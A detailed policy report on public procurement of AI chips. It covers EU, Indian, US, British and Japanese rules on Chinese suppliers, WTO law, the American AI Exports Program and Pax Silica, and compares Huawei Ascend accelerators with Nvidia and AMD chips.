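The first phase of a Lot 1 project needs at least 25,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 910C scores 0.56, so a bidder would need about 45,000 of them. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system scores 7.26 per chip, so a bidder would need about 3,400 chips. The Huawei bid would not automatically fail, and low prices could help it because the tender also compares price per unit of performance. But the bidder would have to obtain, house and power about 13 times as many chips.

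It would also have to satisfy the evaluators on supply-chain security. This criterion covers vendor lock-in, the risk of disruption and compliance with export controls, and is worth up to 8 of the 100 points in the technical evaluation. The technical evaluation makes up 40% of the quality score, so a perfect mark adds only 3.2 points to that score, but a mark below 4 eliminates the bid. The specifications do not define whose export controls count. But BIS considers that using Ascend chips risks violating US export controls, so a bidder proposing them would at least have to show how it would keep its banks and American component suppliers.

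Bidders can strengthen this part of their case with letters of intent from "key global technology providers". The programme's known letters of intent are with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies. Such letters do not normally commit either side to a sale or stop a consortium from buying elsewhere, but they give bidders using American chips evidence that a bidder using Chinese chips would struggle to match. Qualcomm's inclusion also confirms that the published list of scores is open to other chips, because no Qualcomm chip is on it.

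EU subsidy rules also require bidders to disclose large payments from foreign governments. The duty extends to any main supplier whose share exceeds 20% of the tender's value, and a chip maker could easily exceed that share. The Commission can block an award if it finds that foreign subsidies distorted the bid. In 2024 the Chinese train maker CRRC withdrew from a Bulgarian tender after the Commission opened such an investigation.

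The tender therefore explicitly bars companies established in China from the consortium, but it excludes Chinese chips only in practice. A European company could propose a future Chinese accelerator for the second phase without EuroHPC JU having to rewrite the eligibility rules. That accelerator would compete with European as well as American hardware, because bids can earn up to 12 quality points for "EU added value", which includes strengthening Europe's own supply chain. This is nearly four times as many points as they can earn for supply-chain security.

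Nobody outside the process knows yet which chips the bidders have chosen. The original deadline was 12 November 2026. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to complete their budget procedures. The Lot 2 deadline remained 3 December 2026.

### The promise to buy American chips

In a joint statement of 21 August 2025 that settled the main terms of a trade deal with the United States, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States promised in return to try to make chip exports easier once those requirements were in place.

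The statement is a political commitment, and the Commission cannot order private companies to fulfil it. The gigafactories could not easily fulfil it alone either. EuroHPC JU estimates that each will cost at least €4–5 billion, or €28–35 billion for all seven (roughly $31–39 billion), and that has to cover much more than chips. Most of the $40 billion would have to come from cloud companies and other private buyers, who might well have bought American chips anyway.

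The security clause is meant to stop American technology in Europe from reaching China, which calls for customs checks, screening of tenants and controls on resale. It does not commit the EU to keeping Chinese equipment out of European data centres, so a government could comply fully and still buy a Huawei server, although the US government probably would not welcome this.

### The Cybersecurity Act: from countries to companies

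In January 2026, the Commission proposed a broader way to exclude Chinese suppliers in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2. It would let the EU designate a whole country as a cybersecurity concern. Companies linked to that country could then become high-risk suppliers, the EU's term for suppliers whose ties to a foreign state pose a security risk. Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026) reports that the draft would exclude listed countries and suppliers from relevant supply chains in 18 sectors. These appear to be the sectors covered by the EU's existing cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which include data centres and cloud services.

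China was the obvious target of the proposal, although the text named no country. According to Clubic's *L’UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber*, Beijing objected that the proposal broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules and intruded on member states' powers over national security. Some member states also had doubts. Xinhua reports that the Dutch justice minister warned parliament in June of far-reaching economic, legal and geopolitical consequences, and found the criteria for designation unclear.

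Opponents of the proposal also produced large cost estimates. A study by SEO Amsterdam Economics put the first-year loss to Dutch businesses at between €290 million and €2.2 billion. The Netherlands China Business Council, whose members have an interest in trade with China, commissioned the study, and its wide range suggests the result is uncertain. In September, 17 European telecoms executives warned that replacing equipment could cost their industry up to €40 billion, according to Global Times' *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026). They know the subject but are hardly neutral, since they would have to pay much of that cost. Neither figure is much use for estimating the cost to AI computing, because European AI data centres have few if any Chinese accelerators to replace, while European mobile networks contain a great deal of Chinese equipment.

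In late November 2026 the member states removed country designation from their version of the text. *ΕΕ* (2026), a report in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος based on Politico's reporting, attributes the change to pressure from national capitals and notes that the Netherlands had urged the EU to consider possible retaliation. The EU had also just reached an agreement with China on electric cars. The Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels welcomed the removal as a constructive step.

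The member states kept the power to restrict individual companies. EU-wide risk assessments of each sector would still consider "non-technical risks", such as a foreign government's influence over a supplier, and Chinese manufacturers including Huawei could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026). The Commission had proposed that mobile operators remove risky equipment within 36 months, but Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that member states would prefer a flexible deadline that takes account of the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

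For AI chips, the change matters most to lesser-known suppliers. Huawei is an obvious candidate for any list of risky companies, since the Commission has pressed for years to remove it from mobile networks. A designation of China might have covered Cambricon, Hygon and other Chinese chip designers without much individual scrutiny. If the EU has to assess each company, they could remain free to sell until somebody gathers evidence against them.

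None of this is law yet, because the member states have only settled their own negotiating position and the European Parliament still has to agree to the final text. Clubic describes the designation of whole countries as now impossible, but Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, treats the change as reported rather than confirmed. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal who is one of the members of Parliament working on the text, told Politico that refusing even to name risky countries could cost the EU geopolitical influence, according to *Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой* (2026), a Russian-language report. Parliament could therefore try to restore the provision.

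### India, the United States, Britain and Japan

India screens bidders by nationality. Rule 144(xi) of its General Financial Rules, introduced in July 2020 after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese troops on their border, allows the government to restrict bidders from countries that share a land border with India. These bidders must first register with a government committee, and registration requires political clearance from the foreign ministry and security clearance from the home ministry. Neighbours that receive Indian credit or development aid are exempt, so the rule mostly affects Chinese companies. It also covers their subsidiaries in other countries, companies with a controlling Chinese owner and consortia with a Chinese member.

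The Indian rule is looser on components. The finance ministry has clarified that bidders may use parts from unregistered vendors but may not simply resell those vendors' finished products. An Indian company could therefore argue that a Chinese accelerator in its own server is only a component. The IndiaAI Mission has apparently not had to decide on that argument. In its first large round, in January 2025, private data centres offered it 18,693 accelerators, designed by Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon. The operators had commercial reasons to choose those chips, so the result is poor evidence of the rule's effect.

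The government may soon drop the registration requirement. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the finance ministry planned to do so as relations with China improved, and that the prime minister's office would make the final decision. A bidder would need to check the orders in force on the day of the tender.

Section 889 of the American defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by Huawei or ZTE, and certain equipment from three other named Chinese companies. It also bars agencies from contracting with any company that uses such equipment as a substantial part of its systems, even when the contract has nothing to do with that equipment, and prohibits spending federal grants and loans on it. A European cloud company that wants American federal customers therefore has reason to keep Huawei's switches out of its whole business. It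 is less clear that section 889 covers Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators, which are not telecommunications equipment in the ordinary sense, but it could well cover the network switches in a Huawei AI cluster.

From 23 December 2027, section 5949 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying electronic products that contain semiconductors from the foundry SMIC or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, subject to exceptions and waivers. The ban would cover a server containing an Ascend chip with a die made by SMIC, whoever built the server, and an American server with CXMT memory. Congress gave suppliers five years to prepare. They will have to trace parts through several tiers of subcontractors, which is much harder than checking who owns a bidder.

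Britain decides company by company whether to exclude suppliers under the Procurement Act 2023, which has been in force since February 2025 and contains no general ban on Chinese chips. A public body can exclude a supplier that threatens national security, and ministers can put a supplier on a debarment list that binds all public bodies for the types of contract it specifies. Buyers may also disregard a bid from a company whose country has no procurement agreement with Britain, or a bid that relies on such a company as a subcontractor. China has no such agreement, so a British university could reject a Chinese server builder's bid without first proving that the company is a security threat.

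Japan relies on consultation, and its rules name no country or company. Under a December 2018 agreement between ministries, a ministry buying sensitive information technology assesses the supply-chain risk and seeks advice from the government's cybersecurity office. The ministry may then ask the bidder for different equipment. Japanese media understood the policy from the start as a way to exclude Huawei and ZTE. The government also has influence over the private AI data centres it subsidises, such as Sakura Internet's, because it approves their plans under a 2022 economic security law. This approach avoids a public quarrel with Beijing, but makes it hard for outsiders to find out how often ministries have turned down Chinese equipment, or why.

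### Excluding the chip or the integrator

An integrator assembles chips, memory and networking into a working system. Lenovo, a Chinese-owned server builder, has done this for some of Europe's best-known public supercomputers. It built SuperMUC-NG near Munich with Intel processors. It also supplied the general-purpose section of MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, which EuroHPC JU co-financed, again with Intel processors. The French company Eviden supplied that machine's other section, which has Nvidia accelerators. Neither supercomputer contains Chinese AI chips.

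A government worried only about Chinese processors would have no objection to machines that a Chinese integrator builds with other processors, but one worried about Chinese companies might, because an integrator often supplies the firmware and maintenance as well as the hardware. The rules treat Chinese processors and Chinese integrators very differently.

| Rule | Lenovo server with Nvidia chips | European server with Huawei chips made by SMIC |
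|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories tender | Eligible; Lenovo can be a supplier | Eligible, but likely to score badly |
| India's Rule 144(xi) | Lenovo must register before it bids | Arguably allowed, with the chips as components |
| US section 889 | Lenovo is not named | Depends on whether the product counts as telecommunications equipment |
| US section 5949, from December 2027 | Allowed if no listed company made any chip inside | Barred |
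| EU Cybersecurity Act, as the member states would have it | Allowed unless the EU restricts Lenovo | Allowed unless the EU restricts Huawei |

American export law also complicates a Lenovo bid. Lenovo has main offices in Beijing and North Carolina, and its parent is a Hong Kong company. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the headquarters test may apply. A European ministry that orders Nvidia servers from Lenovo should ask whether Lenovo needs a licence to receive the accelerators and, if so, whether it has one. This question does not arise for Intel's ordinary server processors, which is one reason Lenovo's past European contracts only partly show what it can supply now.

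### Do these rules break trade law?

China's trade promotion agency argues that CSA2 goes beyond what security requires and conflicts with basic WTO rules, according to Global Times' *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026). The WTO objection is weak for government tenders, because the WTO's main trade agreements exempt government purchasing from the duty to treat foreign goods and suppliers equally. A separate Government Procurement Agreement restores that duty, but only between its members, which include the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan. China applied to join in 2007 and is still not a member. India is not a member either, so the agreement does not require it to treat any country's suppliers equally.

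The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in October 2024 that companies from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU may take part in a tender if the buyer admits them, but have no right under EU procurement law to equal treatment. The case, *Kolin*, concerned a Turkish construction company that had challenged the award of a Croatian railway contract. In March 2025 the court applied the same reasoning to CRRC Qingdao Sifang, a Chinese train maker that Romania had excluded from a tender for electric trains.

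Both judgments also limit national governments, because the Court held that only the EU may make general rules on access for such bidders. A member state therefore cannot pass a law excluding Chinese companies from all its tenders, as Romania had tried to do. If the EU has not acted, each public buyer decides for itself. A French research ministry could turn away a bidder from Shenzhen in one tender and admit it in the next. The cases concerned companies based outside the EU, but a Chinese-owned subsidiary incorporated in Germany or Belgium normally has the rights of an EU company.

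In June 2025 the EU openly barred Chinese companies from public contracts worth more than €5 million for medical devices, on the grounds that China discriminated against European manufacturers. It also limited the Chinese share of a winning bid to 50%, so that a European company could not resell Chinese devices. China retaliated within weeks with restrictions on European devices. The European Commission could in principle bar Chinese server suppliers in the same way, though it would need evidence that China's procurement market is closed to European suppliers.

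China has a better argument when the buyer is a private company. A mobile operator that replaces its Huawei antennas because of CSA2 is not a government agency, so the procurement exemption does not apply. The EU would have to rely on the WTO's exception for essential security interests. In 2019, a WTO panel decided in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels can review such claims and that the relevant part of the exception requires a war or another emergency in international relations. The EU and China both belong to an interim arrangement for WTO appeals, so China could pursue a case to a final ruling.

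For the gigafactories, public authorities buy computing time, while the consortium buys the chips, mostly with private money. In 2013 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on a Canadian scheme in which Ontario bought renewable electricity on condition that producers used local equipment. It held that the exemption for government procurement did not cover this discrimination, because the government was buying the electricity and not the equipment. An explicit ban on Chinese accelerators in the Gigafactories tender might fall outside the exemption for the same reason. Restricting which companies can take part, and dealing with chips only when scoring bids, gives China less to challenge, though EuroHPC JU may not have had this in mind when it wrote the specifications.

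## What does the United States offer in place of Chinese hardware?

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department named 33 AI packages that its trade officials will promote to foreign governments and companies. Each "full-stack" package combines chips or cloud computing with data services, models, security and applications. Sellers get diplomatic help and priority in licence reviews, but buyers are not guaranteed a licence or a loan. The United States has also brought 19 other countries and the European Union into Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that is so far based on statements of principle. The largest promises of chips have come through separate deals with Gulf states.

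### From an executive order to 33 packages

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days. His order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Executive Order 14320, 2025), aims to have American AI technologies, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide" and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The department announced the programme's launch on the day of the deadline, 21 October, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*, but did not open the call for proposals until April 2026.

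The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export-promotion agency, accepted proposals until 30 June and then announced 78 applications in *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this exceeded expectations. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, cites a Politico report that former Commerce officials had expected far more.

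Commerce designated the first 33 packages on 16 November, about two months later than its timetable had implied. It now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia, according to India New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026). The list could grow, because the department set no limit on numbers and lets rejected applicants revise their proposals.

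Not every package puts accelerators in the buyer's country. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes an offer from Salesforce, an American business-software company, that combines its cloud platform, which runs on American infrastructure, with data tools and AI agents. A ministry that chose it would mostly be buying software and remote computing, and would need a different package if it wanted to own a supercomputer.

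### What a package may contain

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules for "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams that offer a complete package without a particular buyer in mind. Each consortium's leader, the "anchor member", must be an American company with no foreign parent. The package must cover five layers, although a buyer may take only some of them.

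| Layer | Can a non-American company be the main supplier? |
|---|---|
| 1. Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | Only as a "national champion" in its home country |
| 2. Data pipelines and labelling | Yes, unless it is from a country of concern |
| 3. AI models | Only as a "national champion" in its home country, with some flexibility for open-weight models |
| 4. Security | Yes, unless it is from a country of concern |
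| 5. Applications | Yes, unless it is from a country of concern |

For the first layer, Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. This measure is awkward for accelerators made in Taiwan with Korean memory.

Suppose a package contains $100 million of hardware: $60 million of accelerators made in Taiwan, $25 million of American-built servers and switches, and $15 million of European cooling equipment. If the accelerators count as wholly foreign, the American content is 25%. If half their price counts as American because of the design work behind them, it rises to 55%. The notice is unclear about how much design work counts. This may not matter much, since Commerce can approve a package below 51% and reject one above it.

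These rules restrict which companies can take part, but they do not ban all Chinese hardware. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a country of concern, or be majority-owned or controlled by that country, its companies or its citizens. Countries of concern include China, along with Hong Kong and Macau, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. The applicant must disclose any such company that provides hardware for the package without taking part in one of these roles.

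An American server builder could therefore use Chinese optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light to carry data between servers, and declare them. The notice does not define "subcontractor", so the builder would be wise to ask Commerce whether an ordinary parts supplier counts as one. Commerce could also reject the package on security grounds. Lenovo, whose parent is a Hong Kong company, apparently could not join a consortium or maintain the equipment. Huawei's Ascend chips would be much harder to include than transceivers because packages must also comply with the EAR, and BIS presumes that Huawei violated those regulations by producing the chips.

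The rules are stricter for models. Commerce will not designate a package that includes a Chinese developer's open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are published for others to download. GPPi notes that this excludes DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. A consortium can use an open-weight model from, say, France if a majority American-owned company deploys, secures and supports it. The rules cover what the consortium supplies, so they do not stop a buyer from later running DeepSeek on the same servers, though a sales contract might.

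### What designation is worth

Designation makes a package eligible for introductions to foreign officials, a place at programme events, priority in licence reviews and referral to federal lenders. American officials decide case by case which of these serve the national interest. The International Trade Administration states that designation does not guarantee an export licence or finance, and that the US government may still support a competing consortium or a company outside the programme.

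How much a buyer benefits depends largely on its location. Portugal does not normally need a destination licence for Nvidia chips, so a faster licence review would save its science ministry little time. An Indonesian ministry does need one, and a few months' delay can hold up a whole data centre. The limit on renting to Chinese companies would still apply in both countries.

GPPi questions whether the sellers need this help, since most already have sales channels abroad. Salesforce, for example, says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries. Washington may therefore take credit for deals that would have happened anyway. The designations are only weeks old, so there has been little time for evidence to emerge either way. GPPi also warns that choosing packages by a vague test of national interest leaves room for cronyism. The notice lists factors officials must consider,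 including security and compliance with the programme's rules, but gives them no fixed weights.

### A local cloud company with American chips

Suppose the Indonesian government wants a domestic cloud company to own and run a data centre with Nvidia chips. The simplest arrangement is for the company to buy the servers, and any software it wants, from an American-led consortium. As a customer, it would not have to meet the rules for consortium members. It could instead be a local partner that installs and maintains equipment for a government ministry, as long as it is not under Chinese control.

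The government may want more than this and ask for its company to be a joint supplier. Suppose an American server builder provides $120 million of equipment and the Indonesian company provides hosting worth $80 million. Hosting appears to count towards the first layer, because the notice includes cloud services there. The American company would still be the largest supplier, and American content could reach 60% if all of its equipment counts. The Indonesian company can join as an ordinary member.

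With a longer contract, the hosting might be worth $150 million. The Indonesian company would then be the largest supplier, and American content could not exceed 120 ÷ 270, or about 44%. The package would need the exception for a "National Champion Enterprise", a foreign company that leads the hardware or model layer. The commerce secretary would have to consult the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, and then find that the company's participation advances the American national interest. The exception would cover only Indonesia, so the company could not use it to offer the same package in the Philippines.

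GPPi gives the example of Mistral, a French AI company, which could provide the models for a package in France if American partners supplied the hardware. This exception is separate from a reported plan to name more than 25 American companies "AI National Champions". *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, attributes that report to the Wall Street Journal.

A government that wants only chips and hosting may do better with an "on-demand" consortium, which companies form for one deal. The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) explains that such a consortium need only cover the layers in that deal. Commerce planned to open applications on 30 November. The April rules on content and ownership were written for pre-set packages, so a buyer should check whether they also apply to on-demand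 consortia.

In Europe, a designated consortium could not lead a bid for an AI Gigafactory, because the consortium's leader must be American and the tender requires a coordinator under EU control. A European coordinator could still buy the consortium's equipment, but designation does not exempt a seller from competitive tendering.

### Larger promises to the Gulf

On 23 November 2026 Washington agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run there. The deal sets rules for physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

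A government that wants its own company to hold American chips gains far more from a deal like this than from a place in the queue for licence reviews, because the deal names the company and the quantity. The department links the agreement to an economic partnership that it values at $1.2 trillion or more, including Qatari investment in the United States. Few governments can offer as much in return. These deals also take up a lot of officials' time. IFP, a Washington think tank that advised Commerce on the export programme, notes that the Emirati agreements of May 2025 followed a year of intensive negotiation, and doubts that the US government could repeat this in dozens of countries at once.

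### Pax Silica

The State Department runs Pax Silica, an initiative on the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its first members signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025, the date given in The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China*. The United Arab Emirates became the ninth signatory in January 2026, after the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*.

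The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 20 countries and the EU as members of Pax Silica by late June. The newer members included India, Germany, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Kazakhstan. Taiwan was not on the list, despite its importance in chip-making. A separate declaration on AI opportunities drew 35 signatories that month, so press reports of that number do not mean that Pax Silica has 35 members.

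The first nine members and India signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the opening, in which they reaffirm the principle from the December declaration that they will cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". Each government therefore keeps its own rules on suppliers. The clause does not set a quota for American chips or create a common list of banned companies.

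The San Francisco text refers to "hostile actors" who might gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage from sensitive technologies, but does not name China, according to Tseng (2026) in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. China's foreign ministry still saw the pact as aimed at China and objected to "exclusive groupings".

Neither declaration appears to be legally binding. In June, ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) described the coalition as based so far on declarations of principle. The San Francisco text mostly affirms shared aims. Its firmest promise is to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on subjects including supply chains and AI security.

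Members' actions since signing also suggest that the declarations bind them loosely. Five months after the EU joined Pax Silica, its member states dropped country designation from their version of the Cybersecurity Act. Washington has not treated signatures as a reason to relax its own controls either. BIS released the November rule within about a day of the San Francisco signing. The rule placed new restrictions on Singapore and on Israeli chip designers, although Singapore and Israel had both signed.

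Members may gain more from practical schemes such as the "Pax Pass", which Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, announced in June to speed high-value AI goods from trusted partners through Panama. It would use advance approval and cargo checks, according to The National. The pass could shorten delivery times for servers, but it would not replace an export licence.

### Are the packages suitable for poorer countries?

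Before the April rules, IFP warned Commerce that packages built around whole data centres would exclude many developing countries. Some lack reliable electricity, and others have not worked out what they would use AI for. IFP cited Microsoft and G42's planned 1-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, which had reportedly stalled, as an example of building ahead of demand. China could compete in these countries by combining a modest number of chips with other technology.

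The rules address part of this criticism. They set no minimum package size, count cloud services as part of the hardware layer and let a buyer take only some layers. A small health ministry could therefore rent an American service without building anything. But sellers choose which markets to target, and the programme gives them little reason to offer small packages. GPPi also finds that Commerce has given little direction on which countries should come first.

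Local companies are a harder problem. Governments in countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have reason to keep both American and Chinese suppliers available, and IFP expects many buyers to see a long-term American package as coercive. Commerce can point out that foreign companies may lead three of the five layers and take smaller roles in hardware. When it asked for comments, European companies including Nokia, Ericsson, Siemens and SAP showed interest. But these are established multinationals, and a new cloud company in Jakarta has much less to offer an American partner outside its own market. The national-champion exception does not help such a company expand abroad, because the approval applies only in its home country.

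### American and Chinese finance

The executive order relies on existing agencies to help close deals. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* names the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) and the US Trade and Development Agency. EXIM lends to buyers of American goods and guarantees their loans, DFC invests in and insures projects abroad, and the Trade and Development Agency pays for early planning. IFP puts the combined authority of EXIM and DFC at about $305 billion over six years, for projects of every kind. EXIM's leaders have suggested that they may put all of its remaining $100 billion into energy and critical minerals. AI exports would then compete with every other kind of project for DFC's $205 billion.

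China has lent more. AidData, a research group at the American university William & Mary, counted about $2.2 trillion in Chinese state-backed loans and grants abroad between 2000 and 2023, an average of roughly $92 billion a year. The comparison is rough because AidData counts commitments already made, many of them to rich countries, while the American figure is a ceiling on future support. Neither figure shows how much is available for AI data centres. China's way of lending may matter as much as the total. In 2009, the China Development Bank agreed to a $30 billion credit line for Huawei and its customers, which let telecoms operators get equipment and a loan together.

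The United States mainly offers private investment. IFP reports that American companies accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States as of 2025, and it expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. Public agencies can attract more private investment by covering risks that private lenders avoid, such as expropriation or a currency collapse. The Trade and Development Agency claims $231 in exports for every dollar it spent in the 2024 financial year, though some of those sales would probably have happened without it.

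Private investors still need customers who can pay. Qatar can finance its own chips, and Microsoft will build in Malaysia if it expects enough customers for the data centre. A poorer government that cannot promise enough business is more likely to depend on a state lender. For such a government, China's larger lending programme and its habit of financing Huawei's customers could outweigh better American hardware.

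## Are Chinese AI chips good and plentiful enough to be an alternative?

Huawei's newest AI chips can probably train large models, but each does about a fifth as much arithmetic as the Nvidia and AMD chips that a government could order in late 2026. Matching them takes at least five times as many Huawei chips and roughly three times the electricity. The gap is smaller when running a trained model. Supply is the more immediate obstacle, because Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers in China and has sold few abroad.

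### Chip against chip

Huawei makes two versions of its current chip, the Ascend 950. The 950PR is for processing a user's prompt and for recommender systems. The 950DT has faster memory and is for training models and generating answers. The specifications of the newer Ascends below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The speeds of the American chips are their makers' figures for dense arithmetic.

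| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia B300 | about 5 | 279 GB | 8 TB/s | up to 1,400 W |
| AMD MI355X | about 5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 (whole numbers only) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | not published |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | about 600 W |
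| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | not published |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT, due early 2027 | 2 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | not published |

Even Huawei's 960DT will only about match the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H200 on dense arithmetic. The H200 was released in 2023, so Huawei is more than three years behind. Tom's Hardware concludes that the 960DT will be only half as fast as the H200, but its H200 figure of 4 quadrillion operations per second appears to include sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros.

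*華為AI晶片下季進軍南韓 攜手兩家當地企業* (2026), a news report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, states that Huawei's Atlas 350 card, apparently a slightly slower 950PR, draws 600 watts for 1.56 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. If the card is half as fast at 8 bits, as the 950PR is, it would use about 0.77 joules per trillion 8-bit operations. The H200 uses 0.35 and the B300 0.28, so Huawei's card would need nearly three times as much electricity as the B300.

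When a chip runs a model, it has to read much of the model from memory to generate each new word, so memory bandwidth often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. It takes two 950DTs to match the bandwidth of one B300 and five to match its arithmetic speed. A ministry that mainly wants to run existing models would therefore lose much less by choosing Huawei than one that wants to train its own.

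A worldwide memory shortage has pushed up the prices of Chinese AI chips. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. A 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) and an older 910C more than 110,000 yuan. Nvidia publishes no price list, but even at $60,000, a deliberately high guess, its B300 would cost about a third as much per unit of 8-bit speed as the 950DT and about the same as the 950PR. Huawei's prices are for Chinese customers, and a foreign buyer might pay more or less.

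According to 聯合新聞網, Huawei says its 950PR runs models 2.87 times as fast as the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, and costs a quarter as much. But a buyer in Portugal can order Nvidia's H200, which performs nearly seven times as many 8-bit operations as the H20.

### Making up for weak chips with more of them

Training divides the arithmetic among many chips working at once, so a buyer can compensate for slow chips by adding more. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, which together perform about 8.2 quintillion 8-bit operations a second. A full SuperPoD fills 160 cabinets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. One Nvidia rack with 72 B300s performs 0.36 quintillion operations a second, so a buyer could match the SuperPoD with 23 of those racks, or with seven racks of Nvidia's next chip, the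 R200.

Huawei has an advantage in networking. In Nvidia's design, 72 chips share the fastest connections and exchange data with other racks more slowly. Huawei puts thousands of chips on one fast network, which helps with models that constantly move data between many chips.

These totals assume that no chip ever waits. A cluster's useful speed is lower:

useful speed = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation

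Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity used for the model's computations. It tends to fall as a cluster grows, because the chips have to combine their results repeatedly and the slowest chip delays the rest.

The extra connections also draw power. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's earlier CloudMatrix384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, had about 1.7 times the peak 16-bit speed of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s but drew nearly four times the power, or about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. China has plenty of electricity and may accept the extra power use, but it is harder to justify in a country where data centres wait years for a grid connection.

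More chips also mean more breakdowns. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. A cluster with five times as many equally reliable chips would be interrupted about five times as often, and each time training would have to restart from the last saved copy. Huawei says its cloud service is designed to sustain training for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). No independent test of this claim appears to be public.

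It is also unclear how many of the largest systems exist. In July 2026 Huawei showed an Atlas 950 with 1,024 cards, an eighth of the maximum. *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Huawei's claim that customers have deployed more than 1,000 Ascend "supernodes". But the term covers systems of very different sizes.

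### CUDA and CANN

CUDA is both a way of writing programs for Nvidia chips and a large set of libraries, or ready-made code, for matrix multiplication, standard neural network operations and communication between chips. Most researchers never use these libraries directly. They write their models in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that passes each operation to the right library.

Huawei's CANN does the same job for Ascend. A researcher can move a simple PyTorch program in less than a day by installing Huawei's adapter, replacing the references to CUDA and running the program. The move is harder when the program needs an operation that CANN does not support or performs slowly. Teams that train large models often write their own "kernels", small programs that make a chip do one operation very efficiently, and they have to rewrite these for Ascend. They also have to replace the code that connects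 the chips, then check the results against a run on Nvidia hardware, because small differences in rounding can spoil a long training run. For a large model, this can take specialists months.

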